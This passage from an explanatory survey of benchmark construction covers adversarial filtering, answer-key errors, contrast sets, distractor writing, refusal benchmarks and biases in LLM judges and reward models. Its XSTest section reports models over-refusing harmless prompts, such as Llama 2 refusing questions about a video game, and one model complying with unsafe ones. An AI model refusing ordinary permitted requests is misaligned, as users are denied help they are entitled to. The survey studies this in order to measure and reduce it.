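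Their main worry is that filtering rewards a model for being different from the adversary, whether or not it is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each get 900 of 1,000 items right, and that their errors are unrelated, so they both miss only ten of the same items. A designer who filters with model A keeps the 100 items that A gets wrong. Model A scores 0% on these and model B scores 90%, although the two are equally good, because the filter has removed the 90 items that only B gets wrong.

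Bowman and Dahl also point out that filtering can remove a skill from the test altogether. If the adversary handles negation well, for example, few items on negation will survive, and a later model that handles it badly may score no lower as a result. This matters more for a test meant to cover a whole task than for one meant only to look for weaknesses.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues tested how much the choice of adversary matters. They adapted AFLite to filter only the evaluation items, ran it on four datasets with 18 adversary models, and scored all 18 models on every filtered set.

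Stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary (chance is about 33%). The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Some change is expected when the scores all fall in a narrow range near chance, because a few items can move a model several places. Even so, a ranking from such a set is weak evidence of which model is better.

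Models did especially badly on tests that the researchers had filtered with the same pretrained base model. They nearly always fell several places from their rank on the full set, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. ANLI showed signs of the same effect. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on the two rounds in which it had been the adversary, while most other models scored at about chance. In a workshop version of the paper with the same title, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added TextFooler, a method that alters existing items, and reported that all three approaches can make rankings unstable.

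Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They propose using many models with different designs at once so that a test doesn't depend too much on one model, and they note that ANLI's results did not differ dramatically between models. They would preserve coverage by scoring models on the newest items, all earlier rounds and good conventional test sets. They don't regard a changing benchmark as a serious obstacle to comparison, because machine translation contests have long used new test sets from year to year. They also argue that worst-case performance is more interesting than average performance when people will rely on a system in critical settings.

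They concede that they can't account for future models and can only assume that a varied group of current models is a reasonable stand-in.

Bowman and Dahl would accept periodic adversarial contests alongside a conventional benchmark, and Kiela and colleagues would keep conventional tests alongside the adversarial ones. They disagree about whether adversarial items should supply the main score. Part of the dispute is about money. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Discarding the items that every model gets right avoids that expense but introduces the distortions that Phang and colleagues found.

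As a further safeguard, AdvScore (2025), a measure of how adversarial a dataset is, counts an item as adversarial only if people still do well on it. HellaSwag would probably do well under this rule, since people score 95.6% on it. The rule excludes items that neither people nor models can answer, but a test can still be harder for models related to the one used to filter the items than for other models.

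### How filtering collects wrong keys

Almost every large test contains some wrong answer keys. In an unfiltered test they lower the maximum score only slightly, so their effect is easy to ignore. Filtering makes them a much larger share of the test, because a capable model will usually be marked wrong on an item whose key is wrong.

If 5% of 1,000 items have wrong answer keys and the adversary gets 90% of the sound items right, it fails 95 of the 950 sound items. If it never happens to choose a wrong key, it also fails all 50 faulty items. The filter then keeps 145 items, of which 50, or 34%, have wrong keys. A perfect model would score only 66% on this test.

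In general, if a share *e* of the keys is wrong and the adversary gets a share *a* of the sound items right, the share of wrong keys among the surviving items is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

The problem gets worse as the adversary gets better, because fewer sound items survive to dilute the faulty ones:

| Adversary's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Share with wrong keys |
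|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

This result depends on the assumption that the adversary never chooses a wrong key. If it matched wrong keys as often as sound ones, filtering would leave the share of wrong keys at 5%. Something like this may have happened when Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on artificial data with some labels deliberately reversed. AFLite removed most of the reversed items instead of keeping them. Only items that also contained an artificial cue had been reversed, so the classifiers could perhaps predict even the wrong labels from the cues. A filter that learns from a dataset's own labels can learn to predict systematic labelling errors in this way, but not random ones.

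Evidence from real datasets fits the calculation, though it doesn't confirm the exact numbers. Each evaluation item in MultiNLI and SNLI has labels from five annotators. Phang and colleagues found that these annotators had agreed strongly about the items the filter removed in its first round, but that the stronger the adversary, the less they had agreed about the items that survived. Low agreement doesn't prove that a key is wrong, because the item may be ambiguous or so difficult that careless annotators slipped. Phang and colleagues could not tell which explanation applied.

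In HellaSwag, people could answer only 60% of the items from video captions after BERT had filtered the distractors. The filter had evidently kept many generated endings that were as plausible as the real one, which has the same effect as a wrong answer key. Zellers and colleagues had workers read the endings over several rounds, replaced those that seemed realistic and kept the contexts on which workers agreed most. The human score rose to 94%, and BERT's rose from about 26% to about 52%, so a good part of the apparent difficulty had come from faulty items.

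It is therefore better to check the answer keys after filtering than before. An earlier check leaves some errors behind, which the filter then concentrates, and it has far more items to cover. In the example above, if reviewers caught 45 of the 50 wrong keys among the 145 surviving items and removed those items, the share of wrong keys would fall back to 5%. Items that people write against a model need the same check, because a writer who mislabels an item will also appear to have fooled the model.

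### A filtered exam that stronger models could still guess

In 2026 Ovcharov tested whether filtering a test against one model also protects it from a better model. The items came from an exam for candidates for Ukraine's appellate courts, which the state body that selects judges had published with its official answer keys. The exam has 11,990 usable items with four options each. Many options are complete legal statements, so a reader who knows the law can reject some of them without seeing the question. For example, one item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option uses the civil code's phrase, "minor everyday transactions", while a distractor replaces "minor" with "various".

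Ovcharov used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the adversary, showing it the options of each item without the question eight times, in eight randomly drawn orders. He rejected every item on which Haiku chose the key five or more times, because guessing would produce that result on only 2.7% of items. Haiku chose the key in 38.3% of all attempts. Its successes were concentrated in certain items, including 1,419 that it got right all eight times, where chance predicts fewer than one. The filter kept 8,128 items, or 68%.

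With the question still hidden, Haiku scored 0.204 on the remaining items. This is below the 0.25 expected from guessing because the filter had kept the items on which Haiku tended to choose a distractor. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 0.515 on the same items without the questions, so many could still be answered from the options alone, which Haiku's score did not show.

| Model | Score with the question hidden | Score above its position habit |
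|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (adversary) | 0.204 | −0.043 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | +0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | +0.081 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.274 | +0.031 |

The right-hand column subtracts what each model would score from its preference for certain answer positions. Of the 17 models Ovcharov tested besides the adversary in the main comparisons, only four got a sizable advantage from the options, and the other 13 gained 0.031 or less.

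The rejected items had a real fault. On a sample of them, 11 of 12 other models scored between 0.518 and 0.789 with the question hidden, so the options that gave the answer away to Haiku usually gave it away to other models too. But the filter missed items that a stronger model could guess and Haiku could not. A designer who checked the result only with the model used for filtering would not detect them.

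Another possible explanation is that the models had memorized the exam, which had been public since July 2024. To test this, Ovcharov hid one of an item's distractors and asked models to reproduce it. The examiner invents a distractor's wording, so a model can't derive it from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests that they had seen some of the exam. But they were no better at guessing the answers to those items than to the others, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for those two models. GPT-5.6 was not part of this test.

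Ovcharov's filter removes fewer items than one that shows the adversary the whole item, so wrong answer keys make up a smaller share of what remains. It keeps two thirds of the items, so if 5% of the original keys were wrong and every one of those items survived, their share would rise only to about 7%.

Rewriting the distractors did not make the exam neutral either. Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions in the same field of law, matched for type and length, so that every option was a genuine statement of law. On 197 items, Sonnet 4.6's score with the question hidden fell from 0.386 to 0.168, well below chance, while its score with the question visible fell only from 0.792 to 0.746. A score below chance means that the options still contain a cue, which now points away from the correct answer. Ovcharov considers the new set as exploitable as the old one, since a test-taker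 could reverse the model's choice. This seems too pessimistic on these figures alone. Someone who ruled out Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three options would score about 0.28, close to chance, though a model's full ranking of the options might reveal more.

LEXam, the law benchmark with options such as "i and iii", needed no filtering. On its 1,655 four-option items, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 0.228 without the question, and 0.642 and 0.808 respectively with it. Its options contain no legal claim for a model to recognize, so they help a stronger model no more than a weaker one, whereas filtering had protected the Ukrainian exam against the model that did the filtering.

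## Boundary items: small changes that alter the right answer, from 2020

Adversarial filtering uses a model to select which items stay in a test, so the result depends on the choice of model. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) created test items without using a model. Researchers who knew a dataset well, usually its authors, slightly changed individual items from its test set so that a different answer became correct.

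A model gets two pictures and a sentence in one of the datasets and must judge whether the sentence is true. In one item, the sentence correctly states that two chow dogs of similar color and pose are face to face in one picture. Changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes it false. The rest of the item stays the same, including any cue that gave the answer away. A model that relied on such a cue will give both versions the same answer and get one wrong.

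### Contrast sets and contrast consistency

Gardner and colleagues give a general definition. Let *x* be the original item, which they call the pivot, and let *d* measure the distance between two items. The local decision boundary around *x* consists of every item within a chosen distance ε of it, together with that item's correct answer:

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}

The local decision boundary is a set of labeled items, not a line between them. A contrast set is a sample of these items, usually ones whose correct answer differs from the pivot's. A model shows contrast consistency on a set if it answers every item in the set correctly. In the published results, the set includes the pivot.

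No formula measures the distance between two questions well, so the experts decide what counts as a small change. They start from a list of the abilities the dataset should test. For DROP, which asks about numbers and events in a passage, they added reasoning steps, replaced words such as "shortest" with their opposites, and changed the order of events. Most edits took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Edits to grammatical analyses took about 15 minutes each.

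The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one of the best models of the time on each. Every model scored lower on the edited items, by 4.6 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows five of the ten datasets. The last three columns are percentages, though the scoring measure varies between datasets.

| Dataset and task | Edited items per set | Original test | Edited items | Whole set right |
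|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 1.0 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two pictures? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP: questions about numbers and events | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 1.0 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last column counts a set as correct only if every answer in it is right, which lowers the figure even if the edited items are no harder than the originals. If a model gets 90% of items right and its errors are independent, it gets a whole set of four right with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For a set of two the figure is 81%, and for a set of ten it is 35%. Consistency figures for sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

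A better comparison is with the figure that independent errors would produce. For IMDb, multiplying the two accuracies gives 79%, close to the actual 77.8%, so consistency adds little to what the accuracies already show. For UD English, the same calculation gives 30%, but the model got only 17.3% of the pairs right. (These products assume that the model's accuracy on the pivots matches its accuracy on the original test, so small differences mean little.)

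The UD English items explain the gap. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A program that always attaches the phrase to the same word gets only one sentence of each pair right. The program Gardner and colleagues tested scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark of grammatical analysis, but they conclude that it could almost never change its choice based on the phrase's content.

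BoolQ shows the opposite pattern. If the model's errors had been independent and every set had been of average size, it would have got only about 17% of the sets fully right. It actually got 59.0%, so its errors must have clustered in a minority of the sets.

Failing a contrast set shows that a model doesn't separate the cases correctly near that item, but passing doesn't confirm that it does, because the experts can write only a few of the possible edits. Gardner and colleagues add that the same is true of ordinary tests.

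### Wrong answers that people really give

Teachers have long collected another kind of boundary item from their students' mistakes. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, published a multiple-choice test that makes students choose between Newton's account of motion and common-sense alternatives. A test of this kind is called a concept inventory. The paper lists 28 misconceptions and the wrong options that suggest each one. They include the beliefs that heavier objects fall faster and that the heavier object in a collision exerts the greater force. The University of Maryland's *The Force Concept Inventory (FCI)* calls the wrong options, or distractors, "malicious" because they come from research into students' most common misconceptions. Wind and Gale (2015) call items built this way "distractor-driven".

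Hestenes and colleagues hold that errors on the inventory are usually more informative than correct choices. If a student repeatedly picks the options in which heavier objects fall faster, a teacher can see what the student believes and respond to it, whereas picking an absurd option shows only that the student doesn't know the answer.

Good distractors also make correct answers more informative. Suppose half of a class understands falling objects and the other half believes that heavier ones fall faster. Of the students who understand, 90% choose the key. If one distractor states the misconception, perhaps 15% of the others choose the key, so a student who answers correctly has an 86% chance of understanding. If all the distractors are silly, perhaps 50% of the others choose the key, and that chance falls to 64%. (These numbers are invented.)

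Even with well-chosen distractors, students can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their answers and found that those who understood a concept rarely chose a wrong option. However, students fairly often chose the right option for non-Newtonian reasons. One item failed because students could also get the correct answer by assuming that the stronger of two forces wins. The paper therefore treats any score that isn't high as an upper limit on what a student understands.

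Near-miss answers are equally useful for testing graders. Later designers used answers with subtle errors in RM-Bench, answers with planted errors in JUDGEREVA, and incorrect programs that pass their tests.

### How well language models write distractors

Collecting students' errors takes years, so many designers now ask a language model for distractors. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for distractors, using a short prompt with the question and the correct answer. The questions came from exams in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and general science. The models often wrote the same distractors as one another but seldom the same ones as the human writers. Using a second model may therefore add less variety than a designer would expect, though a more elaborate prompt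 might have done better.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that math problems written by six models were much more alike than those written by people. About 81% of the models' problems asked for a computation, compared with 49% of the human ones, and fewer than 1% asked students to analyze something.

Model-written distractors can also introduce a new cue. Zotos and colleagues measured how prominent each option was in Wikipedia, without looking at the question. On the four-option science questions, where chance is 25%, always picking the most prominent option would score 34.0% with the original distractors, 39.0% with those from Qwen3-80B, and 20.4% with those from Gemma 4.

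Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational ASSIST*, tested more directly whether models can predict which mistakes tempt students. They gave four open-weight models school mathematics questions with the correct answers, and asked each model to predict which wrong option was most popular in records of students' answers. If a question asks for 1/2 + 1/3, for example, a model should predict that more students chose 2/5, which comes from adding the numerators and denominators separately, than 1/5, which has no such obvious origin.

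On items with three distractors, the best model identified the most popular one 50.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Over all 236 items, the best result was 47.9%, against 35.8% by chance. With four distractors, only one model even matched chance. Three of the four models also did worse than chance at identifying the least popular distractor, so they would be poor at screening out options that nobody chooses. Reasoning at length didn't help, as the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B identified the most popular distractor 40.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for the ordinary version.

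These scores may understate the models' ability. An item needed only ten student responses, at least one of them wrong, to be included, so the "most popular" error on some items may be partly due to chance. But *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found something similar by having models play students. The simulated students' most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only about 31% to 47% of items.

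Models do better when they are given students' actual answers. In *What Don't You Understand?*, Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026) gave models quiz questions, lecture transcripts and medical students' response patterns, and had them describe the misconceptions behind the errors. Subject experts rated the descriptions excellent. Explaining a known error is easier than predicting one, so a designer who has student data should probably start with it.

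A test for models needs distractors that mislead models, which are not necessarily the ones that mislead students. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark about children's nonverbal social reasoning, has questions with one distractor from an expert and two from a language model. When models answered wrongly, they chose the expert's distractor 22.1% of the time and each model-written one about 39.0% of the time on average. If all three had been equally effective, each would have drawn a third of the errors.

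The model wrote the stronger distractors by this measure. But the comparison doesn't show that every option marked wrong is actually wrong, and a distractor that is also correct would produce many "errors".

*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, had people judge the wrong answers. They marked some in advance as "partially valid" and expected these to be the strongest distractors. Language models had written most of them. In probability-based tests, models assigned these distractors a higher probability than the true answer about two thirds of the time. People can apparently pick out strong distractors from a model's suggestions, even if models can't reliably pick out strong distractors for students.

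### Safe prompts that look unsafe

Refusal tests have a boundary between requests a model should answer and requests it should decline. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with two meanings, as in buying "a can of coke". Others ask about violence in video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers then made small edits to these prompts to produce 200 unsafe ones. For example, they changed a question about killing a Python process (a running program) into one about killing a person.

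The test needs both prompts that a model should answer and prompts that it should refuse. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by answering everything or by refusing everything.

With its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that were harmless because of their context, such as a question about how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty. It usually acknowledged the context but refused anyway. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% of the safe prompts.

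A Mistral model fully refused only two safe prompts, but it complied with even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 did best, refusing all but one of the unsafe prompts and fully refusing 6.4% of the safe ones, mostly questions about fictional characters' private details. Röttger and colleagues attribute the unnecessary refusals to models reacting too strongly to particular words.

Testing a model on safe prompts alone can be misleading. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B that its developers trained to give psychologically informed refusals. It refused only 3.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, fewer than the original model, but it also refused only 17.0% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 59.0% for the original. The training had worked well on the kinds of request it covered, but not on XSTest's unsafe prompts.

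XSTest has several successors. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces 580 prompts in 12 groups, marks the words in each that may trigger a refusal, and adds a multi-turn version. OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that seem toxic. Its hard version keeps the prompts closest to the boundary, according to *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which uses both versions and XSTest to compare refusals across languages.

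A model's own behavior can also vary near the boundary. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts requests into levels of sensitivity. Models refused 0.3% of requests at level 3 and 57% at level 4. Near the boundary, Claude models were 87% to 89% consistent and GPT-5.2 was 75% consistent. A single response to a boundary prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model will usually do.

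### Adding a clause that changes nothing

A model that passes boundary items might still react to changes that don't matter. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested for this with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 problems into templates in which the names and numbers could vary, then generated 50 versions of each. Changing the numbers changes the right answer but not the steps needed to reach it. Models' accuracy held up fairly well when the names changed but fell more when the numbers did.

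In a further experiment, the researchers added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. Here is an invented example: "Maria buys four boxes of 12 pencils, and five of the pencils are shorter than the rest. How many pencils does she buy?" The answer is still 48, but a model might subtract the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and showing the models examples with similar irrelevant information did not solve the problem.

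Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drop as support for their hypothesis that the language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. The drop alone doesn't establish this, because word problems rarely contain useless information, and a model could mistakenly treat every detail as relevant but otherwise reason correctly. The newest models in the study included OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, so the 65% figure doesn't estimate how models of 2026 would perform.

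*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) makes this kind of test more controlled. Each problem lists logical conditions, and the model must decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies them all. The program that generates the problems can vary the conditions that determine the answer independently of those that don't, so researchers can tell whether long reasoning or irrelevant conditions cause a model to fail.

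A model could score well by answering "yes" too often, so it must also supply a working assignment, which a program checks. The main experiment tested seven reasoning models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. One often lost marks by exceeding its output limit, even on problems of moderate size. Failures on longer problems may therefore partly reflect response length rather than faulty reasoning.

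### When the edit leaves the key uncertain

The main weakness of boundary items is that the answer key may be doubtful. An edit meant to change the right answer may only weaken the case for the original answer, and experts may then disagree about which is correct.

Gardner and colleagues checked whether doubtful answer keys could explain the model's losses on edited items. On four datasets, they answered at least 100 original items and one edited version of each, and nobody answered items they had written. On IMDb, their score fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6, so doubtful keys can explain very little of the model's loss. On Quoref, a reading test about who or what a phrase refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1. A sizable part of the model's loss there may have come from edited items that were harder or less clear for everyone.

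Designers can also ask other people to label the edited items without telling them the intended answer. In CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, crowd workers edited reviews to change the opinion of the food or service, and five other workers labeled each result. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examines 529 of these edits, including 89 that had failed to change the intended label according to the majority. (The sample deliberately included more failures than usual.)

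The same study tests whether two language-model judges could replace the extra workers. An edit passed only if both judges accepted it. They rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the 440 good ones. About 220 good edits and 14 failed ones would remain, which raises the share of correct edits from 83% to 94% but discards more than half of the items. Some of the rejected edits may have had other faults, such as awkward wording, that the workers' labels didn't cover. When the judges saw accepted edits again in a different order, they accepted only 86% to 94% of them.

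Requiring two judges to agree may also make the test easier. They are more likely to agree about a clear reversal of opinion than about a subtle one, so the remaining edits are probably further from the boundary. A designer who discards every disputed item may have reliable answer keys but few of the close cases the test was meant to cover.

For refusal prompts, the correct answer depends partly on where the model is used. Röttger and colleagues say only that models should refuse the unsafe prompts "for most applications". Their annotators agreed on whether a response was a refusal in 93.8% to 98.4% of cases, but this does not measure agreement on whether the prompt was safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) predicts that most disputes over XSTest's labels will fall in a narrow band of "safe but sensitive" prompts, such as those where it is unclear whether information is public or private. It attributes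 these disputes to overcautious judges or ambiguous prompts, not to systematic mislabeling. But an ambiguous prompt may not have a single right answer.

Models' answers can help find answer keys that may be wrong. In *GSM-Symbolic*, the researchers reviewed ten random versions of each template by hand, then reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) found 15 questions that all 60 of its models got wrong. Most asked for the best or most appropriate answer, and some had distractors so similar to the key that the question became ambiguous. Checking only the items that nearly every model fails takes little work, but it misses wrong keys that match the answers of several models.

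Interviews can show why an item fails. Hestenes and colleagues dropped two problems from the Force Concept Inventory because students misread them more often than not. They kept another, about the forces on an object, although its best answer required understanding how air pressure produces a small upward force. Only two of the 16 physics graduate students they interviewed really understood this, so the researchers also accepted a second answer.

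## Attractive wrong answers: testing judges for length, position and tone, from 2023

By 2023 many evaluations used a language model as the judge, since a chat assistant's answer rarely matches a reference answer word for word. Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench paper popularized the practice that year. It had GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers from chat assistants, and its choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, according to *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026). The MT-Bench paper also described judges' biases toward answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers they had written themselves, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026).

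A judge can be biased toward longer answers and still show high agreement with people, because longer answers are often better. To find out how much a judge relies on length, designers need pairs in which the longer answer is wrong.

### Good answers to the wrong instruction

Zeng and colleagues built such pairs for LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. They chose this narrow question because people often disagree about which answer is better overall. In AlpacaFarm, an earlier collection of pairs, annotators agreed only 66% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A judge's disagreement with such a label may therefore reflect a difference in taste rather than an error. Whether an answer follows the instruction is closer to a matter of fact, and pairs of researchers who had not prepared the items agreed on 94% of a sample of 80.

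LLMBar has 419 pairs, of which 100 are natural and 319 adversarial. Zeng and colleagues made the largest adversarial group, 134 pairs, like this:

1. Take an instruction from an existing dataset and find its closest neighbor there, leaving out any instruction so similar that the same answer might suit both.
2. Have a relatively weak model, a version of LLaMA with seven billion parameters, answer the original instruction. This is the correct answer.
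3. Take a stronger writer's answer to the neighboring instruction. This is the wrong answer. Depending on the dataset, the stronger writer is ChatGPT, another OpenAI model or a person.
4. Show the pair to four judges based on ChatGPT, in both orders, and discard it if most of the eight verdicts are right.
5. Check the remaining pairs by hand, and correct or discard any without a clear right answer.

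Suppose the original instruction is "Suggest a title for a poem about rain" and its neighbor is "Write a poem about rain". The weak model offers a dull title, and the stronger one writes a good poem. The poem is better written, but the user asked for a title.

For 92 of the other adversarial pairs, GPT-4 wrote the neighboring instruction. For another 47, it wrote a deliberately unhelpful answer that looked good, and the researchers made the remaining 46 pairs by hand. Most of GPT-4's attempts at attractive wrong answers were either correct or obviously wrong.

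When Zeng and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 which answer it preferred, it chose correctly on 93.5% of the natural pairs. It averaged 73.1% over the four adversarial groups and scored only 64.2% on the pairs with neighboring instructions. Doubtful answer keys are unlikely to explain the drop, because the researchers agreed on 57 of the 60 adversarial pairs in their sample and on 18 of the 20 natural ones. Judges based on ChatGPT did no better than chance on the adversarial pairs, but the researchers had selected those pairs in step 4 because they misled ChatGPT. GPT-4 took no part in that filtering, so its result is more informative.

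Changing the prompt recovered some of the loss:

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| The same, with explicit rules | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| Rules, and reasoning before the verdict | 94.5% | 76.6% |
| Rules, plus criteria and a reference answer that GPT-4 writes first | 96.0% | 82.8% |

One of the rules told the judge to prioritize whether the answer honestly carries out the instruction. This raised accuracy by almost eight points, which suggests that GPT-4 had partly been applying a different standard, such as overall quality, rather than failing to notice which answer followed the instruction. GPT-4 was less accurate when asked to reason first than when given the rules alone. Zeng and colleagues observed that its written reasoning often leaned even more toward the better-looking answer.

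The scores are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is a 2023 model. LLMBar also showed that the test set matters when choosing a judge. Different judges and prompts scored about the same on MT-Bench and two other earlier sets, while LLMBar clearly separated the stronger from the weaker.

### The swap test

Evaluators test for position bias by showing the judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. A judge that decides by content picks the same answer both times, while one that always picks whichever answer comes first changes its choice on every pair.

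Zeng and colleagues report a judge's average accuracy over both orders, *A*, and the share of pairs on which it makes the same choice in both, *G*. A stricter rule counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right both times. The strict score follows from the other two figures. On each pair where the judge reverses itself, one verdict is right and one is wrong, so these pairs contribute half their number to *A* and nothing to the strict score *C*:

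*C* = *A* − (1 − *G*)/2

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 averaged 73.1% accuracy on the adversarial pairs and chose the same answer in both orders on 89.0% of them, so its strict score is 67.6%. It reversed itself on 11.0% of pairs and was wrong in both orders on the other 21.4%. Most of its mistakes therefore had nothing to do with position. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4 reconsider whenever its two verdicts conflicted. With the rules in the prompt, this raised the share of consistent choices from 91.0% to 96.0%, but accuracy stayed at about 80%.

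The strict rule lowers the chance score. A judge that guesses at random averages 50% but is right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer drops from 50% to zero. Falcon-180B, an open-weight model from 2023, made the same choice in both orders on 12% of pairs when it reasoned before choosing, so its strict score could not have exceeded 12%.

Some evaluators treat a reversal as a tie instead, as Soumik does in one of his methods. That makes sense when comparing two chat assistants, whose answers may be equally good. But a tie is still a failure in a set like LLMBar, where every pair has a right answer.

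Evaluators can also hide position bias by accident. CALM, a benchmark that tests judges for twelve biases, always shows the better answer first, so a judge that favors the first position looks accurate. Lukassen and colleagues corrected this by putting the better answer first in only half the items.

By 2026, position bias had become small in the strongest judges but had not disappeared. Lukassen and colleagues found that the order of the answers hardly affected five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, reversed its verdict on 32% of LLMBar pairs when the answers were swapped, while several MiniMax models did so on 12% to 15%. Across the paper's eight judges, the more accurate ones reversed themselves less (a correlation of −0.96), partly because a judge that reverses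 itself must be wrong in one of the two orders. In Cao, Liu and colleagues' *JudgeProfile* (2026), which had 21 judges compare answers on qualities such as clarity, the two smallest judges chose the second answer about 80% of the time, regardless of which answer was there.

Soumik calls position bias negligible in five judges from 2024 and 2025, but measured it on pairs of identical answers. A judge can score identical answers as a tie and still favor one position when the answers differ.

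Asking a biased judge the same question several times and taking a majority vote helps little. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five, because it made nearly the same mistakes each time.

### Three styles for every answer

Length and formatting can also bias reward models. A reward model gives each response a score, which developers use to train other models or to pick the best of several responses. Reward models usually read one response at a time, so the order of responses can't affect their scores.

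*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave 4.48 to a response that correctly said the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its reward to 4.66.

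Earlier benchmarks for reward models often took the good response from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the strong model's style. For most of RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had the same model, GPT-4o, write both responses. For chat questions, they prompted it to insert a factual error into a correct response, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled responses until they had one that passed an automatic check and one that failed it.

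They then produced each response in three styles. GPT-4o's first version was usually detailed and used Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. They had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, then summarize that version to make a short one. Each prompt has three correct and three wrong versions, so there are nine ways to pair a correct response with a wrong one.

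The table shows invented accuracies for one reward model:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| **Correct: detailed** | 88% | 72% | 46% |
| **Correct: detailed, Markdown** | 95% | 87% | 74% |

On the diagonal, both responses have the same style, and the average accuracy, which Liu and colleagues call Normal accuracy, is 72%. Below the diagonal, the correct response has the richer style, so a preference for length or formatting helps, and the average (Easy accuracy) is 90%. Above the diagonal, that preference favors the incorrect response, which has the richer style, and the average (Hard accuracy) is 38%.

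The average of all nine cells, 67%, does not show this pattern. A model that judged only content would score about the same in every cell. A model that always chose the richer style, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These are four of the 20 best:

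| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The Skywork model had the best average score but did worse than chance on Hard pairs. It scored 28.4% on Hard pairs in mathematics.

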